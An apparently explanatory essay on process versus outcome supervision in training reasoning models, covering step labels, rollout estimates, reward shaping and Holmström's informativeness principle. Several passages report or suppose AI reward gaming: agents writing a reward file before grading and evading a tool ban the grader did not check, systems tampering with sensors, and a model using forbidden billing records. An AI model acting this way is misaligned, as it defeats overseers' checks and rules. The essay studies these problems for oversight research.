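# Whether step labels carry information beyond what outcomes determine

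## What step labels are and why anyone collects them

Language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate work before they give a result. A developer training such a model can check just the result, or can also judge the steps that led to it. A *step label* is a judgment of one intermediate step, made by a person, a program or another model. Some researchers value step labels because they make training more effective. Others hope the labels will let people supervise how a model works as well as what it produces.

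Take a small problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 24 rolls. How many are left? The answer key gives 36. Suppose a model writes this:

| Step | Text | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The baker made 4 × 15 rolls. | valid |
| 2 | 4 × 15 = 50. | invalid |
| 3 | 50 − 24 = 36. | invalid |
| 4 | So 36 rolls are left. | valid |

Two slips cancel out. A teacher who looks only at the last line gives full marks, while a teacher who reads line by line faults steps 2 and 3. (Step 4 passes because it is true and follows from the line above it.)

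The four lines form one *trajectory*, a complete run from the problem through every step to the final result. The *policy* is the model that produced it, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step, so on another run it might well write 4 × 15 = 60. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final result. Here it is 1 because 36 matches the key. A *rollout* is a continuation sampled from a partial solution. A trainer could cut the baker's solution off after step 2, let the policy finish it ten times, and count how often it reaches 36. Most of those rollouts would probably end at 26.

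*Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training models for long tasks, writes the outcome reward as R(x, τ), the 0 or 1 that a checking program assigns to a completed trajectory τ on a problem x. Training raises the average of R over problems and the trajectories that the policy samples. *VeriGate* (2026) writes a step reward as r(x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>), a function of the problem, the work so far and the next step. This notation doesn't specify what the step reward should measure. It could measure *step validity*, meaning whether the step is true and follows from what precedes it, or *success probability*, the chance that a given policy, continuing from that step, reaches a correct result.

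Outside training there is usually no answer key, so developers build models that predict the marks. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a whole solution ends in a correct result, and a *process reward model* scores each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained the outcome reward model on sampled solutions that a program had graded by final answer, and noted that this method misgrades solutions like the baker's. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. If the four lines above received 0.98, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the product would be about 0.004, and a developer choosing among many solutions would pass this one over.

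"Process reward model" is a loose term. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applies it both to models that classify steps as valid or invalid and to a model that estimates whether a partial solution can still reach the right answer.

### Where step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues released the best-known collection of step labels, PRM800K, with their study. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. The labels therefore mix validity with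 usefulness, since a labeller could mark a true step negative because it seemed unreasonable, or only neutral because it made no progress.

PRM800K provides limited evidence about right answers reached by bad steps. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so they could tell whether each solution ended correctly. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers also chose mostly solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each must have contained at least one mistake the model failed to detect. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the collection end correctly, so relatively few could show a right answer reached by bad steps. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own marks only at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

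Researchers can label steps using sampled rollouts instead of annotators. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes cutting a solution after some step, having a policy complete it several times, and scoring the step by the fraction of completions whose final answer matches the key. If two of three completions succeed, the score is 0.67. Some trainers use that fraction as the label, while others mark the step correct if at least one completion succeeds.

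To find the first mistake in a failed solution, Luo and colleagues cut it at the midpoint and sample completions from there. If any completion reaches the right answer, they treat the first half as sound and search the second; otherwise they search the first. For a solution of M steps, this takes a number of sampling rounds proportional to log M, whereas checking every step takes M. They collected more than 1.5 million labels this way without a human annotator. But because one correct completion is enough, the method would pass a wrong step such as "4 × 15 = 50" if a completion redid the multiplication or reached 36 through a second error. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, that rollout estimates take a lot of computation and can diverge from whether a step is actually correct.

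A language model can also act as the judge, scoring a step when given the problem, the work so far and some criteria. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses separate criteria to score the evidence a model retrieves when answering questions, its development and testing of code, its inspection of images, and its mathematical reasoning. It then adds these scores to a yes-or-no outcome reward. Such labels inherit the judge's errors, which a policy can learn to exploit during training.

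Formal proof checkers avoid that problem within a narrow range. A checker such as Lean accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It would reject 4 × 15 = 50 regardless of what the policy was likely to write next. *VeriLogic* (2026) applies reinforcement learning (training by reward) to logical reasoning that can be checked this way. But a person or a model must first translate each step into the formal language, and the checker cannot detect when a valid formal line misstates the baker's problem.

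### Two reasons for wanting them

One practical reason to collect step labels is that they show where a solution went wrong. On a hard problem most attempts contain an error somewhere, so, as Lightman and colleagues point out, one more verdict of "wrong" adds little. A reward model trained on such verdicts has to infer where each solution failed. The same difficulty arises when developers train the policy directly. *ConsensusBench* (2026) notes that under outcome training every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long trajectory receives the same score. If a fifty-step solution fails because of step 41, training lowers the probability of the forty good steps along with the bad one. Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on outcomes. In an earlier comparison on grade-school problems, however, Uesato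 and colleagues found similar final-answer error rates for both kinds of training.

For this purpose, it hardly matters whether a label comes from a mathematician or a rollout count, as long as it identifies step 41.

The other reason to collect step labels is oversight, and for that purpose their origin matters a great deal. In April 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published an essay titled *Supervise process, not outcomes*. It argued that people often trust work because they understand how it was constructed, even if they haven't seen results from similar work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its parts were well-understood modules. Ought wanted people to have the same grounds for trusting machine learning systems. It proposed splitting a long task into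 short pieces that each make sense alone, an approach known as factored cognition, and having people demonstrate or judge each piece.

Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study's design and risk of bias, throws out the studies that fail, and summarises the rest. Someone can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

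Ought saw two benefits in this. Developers could train models for tasks where outcomes arrive too late or never, such as forecasting over several decades or designing AI policy. They would also avoid rewarding systems that game the outcome measure. Ought argued that a sufficiently capable system will eventually raise its scores in whatever way is easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Minor cases of gaming are already routine. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes training tasks in which an agent could write the reward file before the grading program ran. When the instructions banned a tool but the grading program did not check for it, agents found ways around the ban.

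In the essay, Ought conceded that training a whole system end to end on a single metric will almost always improve that metric, and that computer vision and language processing had both moved toward end-to-end training. In the version posted on the Alignment Forum, Ought credited any new ideas primarily to Paul Christiano, the first author of a 2017 paper on training models from human preferences, and to Jonathan Uesato, who led the grade-school comparison.

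A year later, the oversight argument reached a much larger audience through OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues. It reported better scores and also claimed a safety benefit, because rewarding each correct step directly trains a model to reason in ways that humans endorse. The experiments did not quite test that claim, since Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among finished solutions and chose not to use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. OpenAI also said it did not know how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

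Both of Ought's benefits depend on labels that do not come from outcomes. If nobody will know for thirty years whether a forecast was right, a trainer can't check a rollout against the outcome. If a model can game an outcome measure, labels computed from that measure will reward the gaming too.

### How developers train reasoning models in 2026

Most developers have not followed Ought's advice. Raschka (2026) writes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode, and *ConsensusBench* describes reinforcement learning on whole-trajectory outcomes as the dominant way to train reasoning. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computation than the initial training on text, and that much of it goes into generating rollouts.

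*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes a training process that uses rule-based checks or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model itself evaluates trajectories against written rubrics, and the developers train it to judge and to answer at the same time. They train separate specialist models this way, then train one final model to match more than ten of them. A rubric may well include criteria about method, so the score need not depend only on the outcome, but it applies to a whole trajectory rather than a single step.

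Step labels have lost ground, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts the reasons DeepSeek's researchers gave for an earlier model. A reward model that is itself a neural network invites reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. The researchers also judged that a process reward model's advantage did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training, though it remained good at choosing the best of several responses. A program, by contrast, gives the same response the same score every time and uses almost no computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, adds that such a reward is hard to game only when the program checks what the developer actually wants. These objections concern computation and reliability and do not address what information a good step label contains.

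Step judgments are also still used outside the reward. During the generation of training data for *K2-Horizon*, a second model, the advisor, reviewed the working model's draft whenever the working model proposed to finish, and in some runs at regular intervals as well. The advisor could see the reference solution and the hidden tests, so its judgments still relied on a known answer. It either accepted the draft or prompted a revision without disclosing the answer. The working model alone solved 91,466 of 168,990 tasks, and reruns of the failures with the advisor solved another 31,954. Reruns without the advisor would presumably have solved some of those too, so the advisor's own contribution is smaller than 31,954.

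Lightman and colleagues described the advantage of step labels on a failed solution as showing exactly where the mistake is. Luo and colleagues then tried to find that location using only sampled completions and an answer key. If their method always worked, a human step label would only save time, because a trainer could get the same information by counting how many completions reached the right answer. That would seriously weaken Ought's case. Neither study settles the central question of whether a trainer can learn anything from a step label that enough final results would not also reveal.

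## What it means for outcomes to determine a step label

A trainer who asks whether final results could replace step labels may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the result of a single run determines the labels of the steps in that run. The second is whether the trainer could calculate the labels after running the policy as many times as necessary. The third is whether rewarding good labels alongside right answers changes which policy scores best. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ for the same label.

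### What a single result reveals

Suppose a solution has three steps, each valid with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and the final result is right only if all three are valid. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a theoretical study of inspection in factories and in AI reasoning, makes the same assumption about success. It treats the outcome as the product of the steps' validity marks, each 0 or 1, so one invalid step makes the whole run fail.

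| Invalid steps | Possible patterns | Total probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.729 | right |
| one | 3 | 0.243 | wrong |
| two | 3 | 0.027 | wrong |
| three | 1 | 0.001 | wrong |

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If a step is valid nine times in ten, its label has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and three independent labels have about 1.41. The final result is right with probability 0.729, so its entropy is about 0.84 bits. Because the labels determine the result, learning the result reduces uncertainty about the labels by that same amount, leaving about 0.56 bits (1.407 − 0.843 = 0.564).

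All of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures, because after a success the trainer knows that every step was valid. After a failure, seven patterns of valid and invalid steps are still possible, and the chance that step 1 was invalid has risen only from 10% to about 37%. The trainer's uncertainty is then about 2.1 bits, which is more than it was before the result came in.

The size of the remainder depends on the labelling convention. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a step's correctness as ill-defined after an earlier error, because later steps inherit that error. Under this convention, the label records only where the first error occurred. A failure then leaves three possibilities instead of seven, and the average remainder falls to about 0.43 bits.

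The gap is much wider for longer solutions because a right-or-wrong result supplies at most one bit. With 100 steps, each valid with probability 0.99, the labels have about 8.1 bits of entropy, and knowing the result removes about 0.95 bits.

Success determines every label only if it requires every step to be valid. The baker's solution does not meet this condition, because two invalid steps led to the right number of rolls. It is a *flawed success*, a trajectory that reaches the correct result through at least one invalid step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does not assume that a correct answer implies valid steps, even though its training data had been filtered in a way that helps remove flawed successes. If one in ten of the faulty three-step runs ended correctly, only about 96% of the three-step runs with a correct answer would have all valid steps.

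### The unlimited-rollout test

For a fixed policy, problem and outcome reward, all the runs the policy might produce form a tree. The tree shows the policy's probability on each branch, the outcome reward at each tip, and the position of the step in question, but none of the text. A trainer can collect more than one result per solution, and unlimited rollouts would let the trainer reconstruct this tree exactly. A step label is *outcome-derived* if the tree determines it. It is *independent* if two steps could occupy identical places in the tree and still deserve different labels.

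Outcomes determine a step's success probability by definition, because it is the average reward at the ends of the policy's continuations from that step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the usual rollout estimate "remains anchored to the final target". More rollouts make the estimate more precise without changing what it measures. The label also depends on the policy as much as on the step, so a stronger policy would give the same step a different number.

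Outcomes also determine the label "some continuation succeeds", since the trainer need only find one rollout from the step that scores 1. But with unlimited rollouts this label is nearly useless. Language models usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so some rollout after "4 × 15 = 50" will eventually correct the error and reach 36. In practice the label depends on how many rollouts the trainer samples. A step with a success probability of 0.05 has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten rollouts and a 99% chance in a hundred.

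Outcomes do not determine whether a step is logically valid. Suppose a policy writes "4 × 15 = 50" half the time and "4 × 15 = 60" half the time, then recomputes the product and continues the same way whichever line it wrote. The two branches have the same probabilities and rewards, so they are indistinguishable in the blacked-out tree, even though only the second line is true.

Outcomes can come close to determining validity labels in special cases. In the three-step example, every rollout after an invalid step fails, so a trainer could find the first invalid step by looking for the point where the success probability drops to zero. Only the labels after that point would remain unknown, and the average remaining uncertainty would fall from 0.56 bits to about 0.14. When errors always cause failure, unlimited outcomes can therefore settle a label that one outcome leaves open. This is no longer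 guaranteed if the policy can recover from an error or succeed by luck.

Outcomes more clearly fail to determine the label "used only permitted data". Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict which patients will return within a month, but forbids it to consult billing records. One run opens the clinical notes and another opens the billing records. If continuations from both steps predict equally well, their outcomes don't reveal that only the second run broke the rule. An invalid step tends to hurt a model's chances of predicting correctly, whereas using a forbidden source may well improve them.

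### When the text already settles the matter

A logician might object that the text of a step determines its validity, without any need for outcomes or labels. Anyone can see from the line "4 × 15 = 50" alone that it is false. In Shannon's theory of information, the label's entropy given the text is zero, so a step label on a mathematical argument would carry no information beyond the text.

The same reasoning would make every proof uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi, in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, describe the usual view that a deduction's conclusion conveys only information its premises already conveyed. They point out that this view clashes with the fact that no procedure can decide validity for every formula of first-order logic, and that deciding it is probably intractable even in the simpler Boolean logic. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,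 raise a similar puzzle. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and a short learning algorithm, yet classical accounts of information imply that it learned next to nothing.

Both problems come from assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They start from a set V of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given a text X, is the lowest average error any rule in the set can reach:

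H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f\[X\](Y)

Here f\[X\](Y) is the probability that rule f assigns to the true label after reading the text. The usable information in the text is how much reading it reduces this uncertainty. The measure reduces to Shannon's if V contains every possible rule. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which is useless to a reader who can't break the cipher until someone decrypts it.

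The measure sensibly makes the information in a step label depend on what the learner can check. If a learner can't check a step and has only the base rate that nine in ten steps are valid, it still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label after reading the step. A calculator has no uncertainty about a line of arithmetic, so the label is redundant for it. Fan and colleagues likewise condition on the model's internal representation before it reasons, rather than on the text, when they bound how much a model's reasoning must reveal about step validity.

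Current models can recover some of this information without any labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a step judge on the solutions in PRM800K without the human marks or the answer keys. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks between the steps, measured the probability that an existing language model assigned to each placement across several solutions at once, and trained the judge to favor the more probable placements. The judge located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same model judging each solution alone. The model's standard of correctness presumably came from the large amount of correct human reasoning in its earlier training.

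A step label is independent if counting results cannot supply it. It needn't come from a person, and a capable enough reader may not need it. But even a model that interpreted every line of its own work perfectly could not determine that the hospital had put billing records off limits unless someone supplied that rule.

### Whether the labels change which policy is best

Let J(π) be the average outcome reward of a policy π. If a trainer adds step labels with weight λ, the policy's score becomes J(π) plus λ times the average total of its step labels. The labels change the goal of training only if a different policy now scores highest. Neither passing nor failing the unlimited-rollout test determines whether this happens.

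Suppose two policies write three-step solutions. The first is right in 90% of runs and averages 2.8 valid steps, while the second is right in 70% and averages 2.3. Validity is an independent label here, but the first policy still scores higher at any positive weight on that label.

Training can reward step labels without ever changing the best policy, whatever the labels measure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number called a potential to each state a run can be in, and reward each step by the change in potential. Suppose a partial solution has potential 1 while all its steps are valid and 0 after its first invalid step, and the potential returns to 0 when the run ends. Every run then loses exactly one point, either at its first error or, if it has none, at the end. Because the loss is the same for every run, the outcome reward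 alone still determines which policy is better. The labels affect only when the model receives the penalty, which may make learning easier.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other addition is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves. Other additions can be harmless in a particular task, as with the two policies above, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

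Outcome-derived labels can cause problems when a trainer uses them as rewards in the wrong form. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a two-step example. A model first goes left or right. It then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 on the left, or between 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. The best policy goes left and takes the 1. The labels, however, come from a reference policy that goes left and would take the worse option on either side. Judged by what that policy would go on to earn, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2.

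| Route | True reward | Sum of step values | Sum of changes in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, then 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| right, then 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A success-probability label estimates the step values, or Q-values. A model rewarded only with their sum takes the right-hand route and earns 2/3 instead of 1. If the trainer instead adds the values to the true reward, the wrong route scores higher in this example only when the values have a weight above 2. The last column uses the *advantage*, the change a step makes to the expected reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any reference policy preserve the best policy. This holds because, as with potentials, the changes add up to the final reward minus a starting value that is the same for every route.

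A much smaller weight can do harm when a policy can add steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small language models, warns that rewarding each correct step separately can lead a model to produce too many steps. The same problem arises when the step labels are success probabilities. Suppose one policy succeeds 95% of the time in three steps and another succeeds 90% of the time in ten, with every step labelled at its policy's success rate. The label totals are 2.85 and 9, and a weight of 0.01 on these totals is enough to rank the ten-step policy first.

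Independent labels matter most for ranking methods when the trainer doesn't want the method that scores best. If using forbidden billing records raises the hospital model's accuracy from 80% to 85%, outcome reward alone favours using them. An extra reward for each run that keeps to permitted data reverses the ranking only if it exceeds 0.05.

### The informativeness principle

Economists studying pay met a version of this problem. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent whose actions the principal can't observe, so pay has to depend on something visible, such as sales, which reflect luck as well as effort. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when a further signal, such as a supervisor's report, would allow a better contract. It does so exactly when the outcome is not a *sufficient statistic* for the agent's actions, a result now known as the informativeness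 principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field.

In symbols, let a be the agent's action, x the outcome and y the further signal. The signal is worthless when their joint probability splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action a doesn't appear in the factor containing y, so once the principal knows x, y provides no more evidence about a. When no such split exists, some contract that uses y leaves both parties better off. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), uses burglary insurance as an example of a signal with no value. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the policy should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and ignore the size of the loss. The 1979 paper gives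 an example of a useful signal, in which a repairman's machine may fail because of a part outside the repairman's control. Finding out which part failed improves the contract. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing, though the principle doesn't quantify it.

The parallel with step labels is close for a single run. The trainer corresponds to the principal, the policy to the agent, the final result to x and the step label to y. In the three-step example, a wrong answer is consistent with seven patterns of valid and invalid steps, so the result is not a sufficient statistic for the validity of the steps. A validity label therefore adds information, though a label that copied the final result onto every step would not.

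But an employer sees only one year of sales and can't replay it many times from March, as a trainer roughly can with rollouts. A success-probability label may give a trainer a good deal of information that one result did not, and still be redundant once the trainer has enough further results.

The two situations also differ in what is hidden. In Holmström's model, the principal can't see the agent's action, and a principal who could would pay for the right one. Emadi points out that a model's trajectory is fully readable and that only the verdicts on its steps are missing. Taken literally, the principle would make step labels worthless, because the trainer already has the steps. The labels have value because judging a step takes more computation than reading it, and the learner's computing power is limited.

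The value of a signal also has a different source in Holmström's model than in training a policy. Holmström's agent dislikes risk, and a better signal lets the principal provide the same incentive while exposing the agent to less luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk. A policy trained to maximise average reward resembles that agent. Luck in its rewards slows training but doesn't require compensation for risk.

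In the basic model, the principal also cares how the agent works only because it affects the outcome. Ought's argument for supervising process starts from the concern that a system may raise the measured outcome by means nobody wants. Holmström's later work with Paul Milgrom addresses that problem better. In one version, the agent divides effort between useful work, e₁, and manipulation, e₂. The principal values only e₁ but measures x = e₁ + e₂, so stronger rewards for x bring more of both. The lecture's example is Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. In the model, x has no noise, and more observations of it would never separate the two kinds of effort. A signal that showed e₂ on its own would be valuable even if the agent didn't mind risk.

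## Outcome-derived labels as a way to save samples

Step labels may still be useful to a trainer who only wants right answers, because they can reduce the number of runs needed to learn which behaviour produces right answers.

Suppose a model has two ways to solve a certain kind of problem. One is a shortcut: the model works out a few small cases, guesses a general formula and applies it, which gives the right answer in 90% of runs. The other is a full derivation, which involves more algebra and so more chances to slip, and succeeds in 70%. The trainer doesn't know these rates. After n runs of each method, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of

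√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n) = √(0.3 / n)

With 30 runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, so the true difference of 0.2 is two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Methods that succeed 81% and 79% of the time would take about 3,200 runs each to tell apart.

Now suppose a label on the first step of each method gives that method's exact success probability. After one run of each, the trainer can see that the shortcut's probability is 0.9 and the other method's is 0.7. Outcomes alone would also favour the shortcut after enough runs, so these labels reduce the number of runs needed without changing the ranking. A label for whether a method is acceptable, however, could reverse the ranking.

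### The cost of the rollouts

A trainer who estimates those labels with rollouts saves no samples in this example, because a rollout from the first step of the shortcut is another run of the shortcut. The trainer does save samples when earlier work can be reused. A process reward model trained on rollouts from many problems can estimate the value of a step in a new problem without sampling any continuations, so the original rollouts are spread over all its later uses.

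Rollout labels are also less precise than they look. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that records how many of 16 continuations from each partial solution reached the right answer. If a trainer labelled the shortcut and the derivation this way, the two labels would tie about 6% of the time and the derivation would score higher about 4% of the time. Standard training nevertheless teaches a process reward model to reproduce the observed fraction as though it were the exact probability of success. Li and colleagues instead trained models to predict a range of plausible success probabilities, which is wider where the model is less certain. They then used these models to choose among 16 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, penalising candidates with many uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher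 than with standard training, depending on the underlying model.

Labelling every step multiplies the sampling required. With 16 continuations after each step of a 20-step solution, the policy generates about 3,000 extra steps, as many as in 150 complete runs. Methods that branch at every step need far more samples. A tree with four branches at each of ten steps has over a million endings, and *VeriGate* notes that this kind of growth restricts such methods to very shallow reasoning.

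### What totals reveal about steps

Jia and colleagues ask how much a trainer loses by having only a fixed collection of finished runs and their outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that every step has a true reward, that the outcome is the sum of those rewards, and that the sum lies between 0 and 1. The trainer starts with a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded outcomes. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of any policy π then satisfies

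|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H<sup>3/2</sup> · √( C(π) · log(M/δ) / n )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J(π) | the true average outcome reward of policy π |
| Ĵ(π) | the average reward of π according to the fitted step rewards |
| ≲ | "at most", up to a constant factor |
| H | the number of steps in a trajectory |
| C(π) | coverage: the most that π overuses any choice at any point, relative to the policy that produced the data |
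| M | the number of candidate reward functions |
| δ | the probability that the bound fails |
| n | the number of trajectories with recorded outcomes |

For a fixed error, the number of trajectories needed grows with H³, so doubling the length of the task requires about eight times the data. This is a large but manageable increase. Researchers had expected a much larger one, because a new policy may produce whole trajectories that rarely appear in the data. Suppose the policy that produced the data chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The new policy's usual trajectory appears in the data about once in a million runs. But at any single step, the new policy takes the first option only twice as often as the old one did, so C(π), the quantity the theorem depends on, is only 2.

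A two-step case shows what the fitted rewards can and can't reveal. Suppose a model first chooses whether to draw a diagram and then whether to check its arithmetic. Here are two different sets of step rewards:

| Choice | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| draw a diagram | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| skip the diagram | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| check the arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| skip the check | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both sets give the same totals: 0.9 for a diagram with a check, 0.8 for a check alone, 0.5 for a diagram alone and 0.4 for neither. A trainer therefore could not work out which set is true from any number of outcomes. A trainer can learn from outcomes that a diagram adds 0.1 and a check adds 0.4, which is enough to pick the best policy. But a trainer who read the rewards as scores for the quality of each step would give the diagram 0.4 under one set and 0.1 under the other.

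The same case suggests why the theorem holds. A fitted reward function could contain errors that cancel along a trajectory. If it overrated both first-step choices by 0.3 and underrated both second-step choices by 0.3, every total would still be right, and the errors would do no harm. If it overrated only the diagram and underrated only the check by the same amount, the errors would cancel in runs that contained both. But they would make the totals wrong in runs with a diagram and no check, which are common in the data. Errors that remain after fitting therefore mostly cancel under the new policy too.

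This argument requires different trajectories to pass through the same situations. A language model's situation at any point is normally the whole text so far, so checking the arithmetic after drawing a diagram and checking it without one are separate choices. A trainer could then match every outcome by setting both first-step rewards to zero and crediting each total to the second step. In discussing one popular training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when steps are individual tokens, the coverage term reverts to the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially. The better bound might hold again if a trainer could treat texts with the same meaning as one situation, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

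The assumption that an outcome is the sum of its step rewards is just as important. For a right-or-wrong answer, a trainer can always satisfy it by giving the last step the whole reward and every earlier step zero, but recovering those rewards from outcomes doesn't help evaluate the earlier steps. If the rewards instead mark whether each step is valid, the assumption fails for the baker's solution, which earned full marks with two valid steps out of four.

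Trainers who turn rollout estimates directly into step rewards still need to use advantages rather than Q-values, for the reason the left-or-right example gave.

### How much the missing labels cost

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data a trainer needs when it sees only total rewards. Each of the H steps in their setting can earn up to 1, so totals run up to H. With good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy from totals alone takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Earlier work had shown that a trainer who sees every step reward needs at least on the order of H³/ε². Having only totals therefore multiplies the data needed by at most about H, or 20 for a 20-step task, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Ren and Xie's hardest case is a simple chain with two options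 at each step and no randomness in what follows. A trainer has nothing to learn there except the rewards, so the extra data is needed because the trainer sees only their sum.

A different model of the problem gives a smaller saving. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, predicts that step labels reduce the number of labelled examples needed to train a verifier of reasoning chains by a factor on the order of n/ln n, where n is the number of steps and the chains meet a non-redundancy condition. At 20 steps that is about 6.7, which matches the factor measured in the thesis's experiments. However, marking all 20 steps of each example in the smaller set takes about three times as many judgments as marking only the outcomes in the larger one.

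Jia and colleagues' limits on how the runs were collected and on how the outcome depends on the steps both matter in practice. Most reinforcement learning on language models is online, meaning that the model keeps producing new runs as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to that setting. With suitable coverage, its method needs only about H times as many runs as a comparable method that uses step rewards. However, a learner can't simply fit the rewards first and then decide what to try, because a mistaken fit may steer it away from the runs that would expose the mistake, and in the worst case it never recovers.

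In the same paper, Chen and colleagues show that learning from outcomes alone can take far more runs even when tasks are short. They construct a problem with only two steps, whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The number of runs a learner needs grows roughly with d² if it sees step rewards, but exponentially in d if it sees only outcomes. The step rewards are easy to learn from because they follow a simple formula, which is hidden when they are added together.

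### The critical horizon

Emadi reaches a much less favourable conclusion about long chains of reasoning. The analysis compares two hypotheses about step t in a run of H steps, one that the step is valid and the other that it contains an error. Everything after that step works the same way under both hypotheses. The quantity Δ² measures how much the two hypotheses differ in the state of the work they predict immediately after step t.

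Later steps blur this difference, because sound work and faulty work can lead to the same next state. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, at most η<sup>H−t</sup>Δ² remains by the end. A trainer who sees only final results then needs at least about 1/(η<sup>H−t</sup>Δ²) runs to tell a valid step from an error. Turned around, this formula gives the *critical horizon*, the furthest back from the end that a trainer with n runs can hope to judge a step:

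H<sub>crit</sub> ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million runs, the critical horizon is ln(100,000)/ln(1/0.9), or about 110 steps. Doubling the number of runs adds fewer than seven steps. Judging a step 160 steps from the end would take about 200 million runs.

A small change in η affects the critical horizon more than a large change in n. Suppose the work is always either on track or off track, and each step has the same small chance p of switching it. Emadi shows that η is (1 − 2p)² in this case. The example's η of 0.9 corresponds to a p of 2.6%. Raising p to about 8% lowers η to 0.7 and shortens the critical horizon for a million runs from 110 steps to 32.

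More rollouts from the same partial solution may not help much either. Emadi argues that such rollouts tend to succeed or fail together because they inherit the same earlier mistakes. If their outcomes have correlation ρ, then any number of them gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent rollouts. For a language model's solutions to grade-school problems, Emadi estimated ρ at about 0.49, which puts the limit at about two independent rollouts. This limit matters when a trainer uses the rollouts to learn about a kind of step in general, since they all come from one example of it. It doesn't prevent the trainer from estimating that one partial solution's success probability, because the average of rollouts sampled independently from it by a fixed policy does approach that probability.

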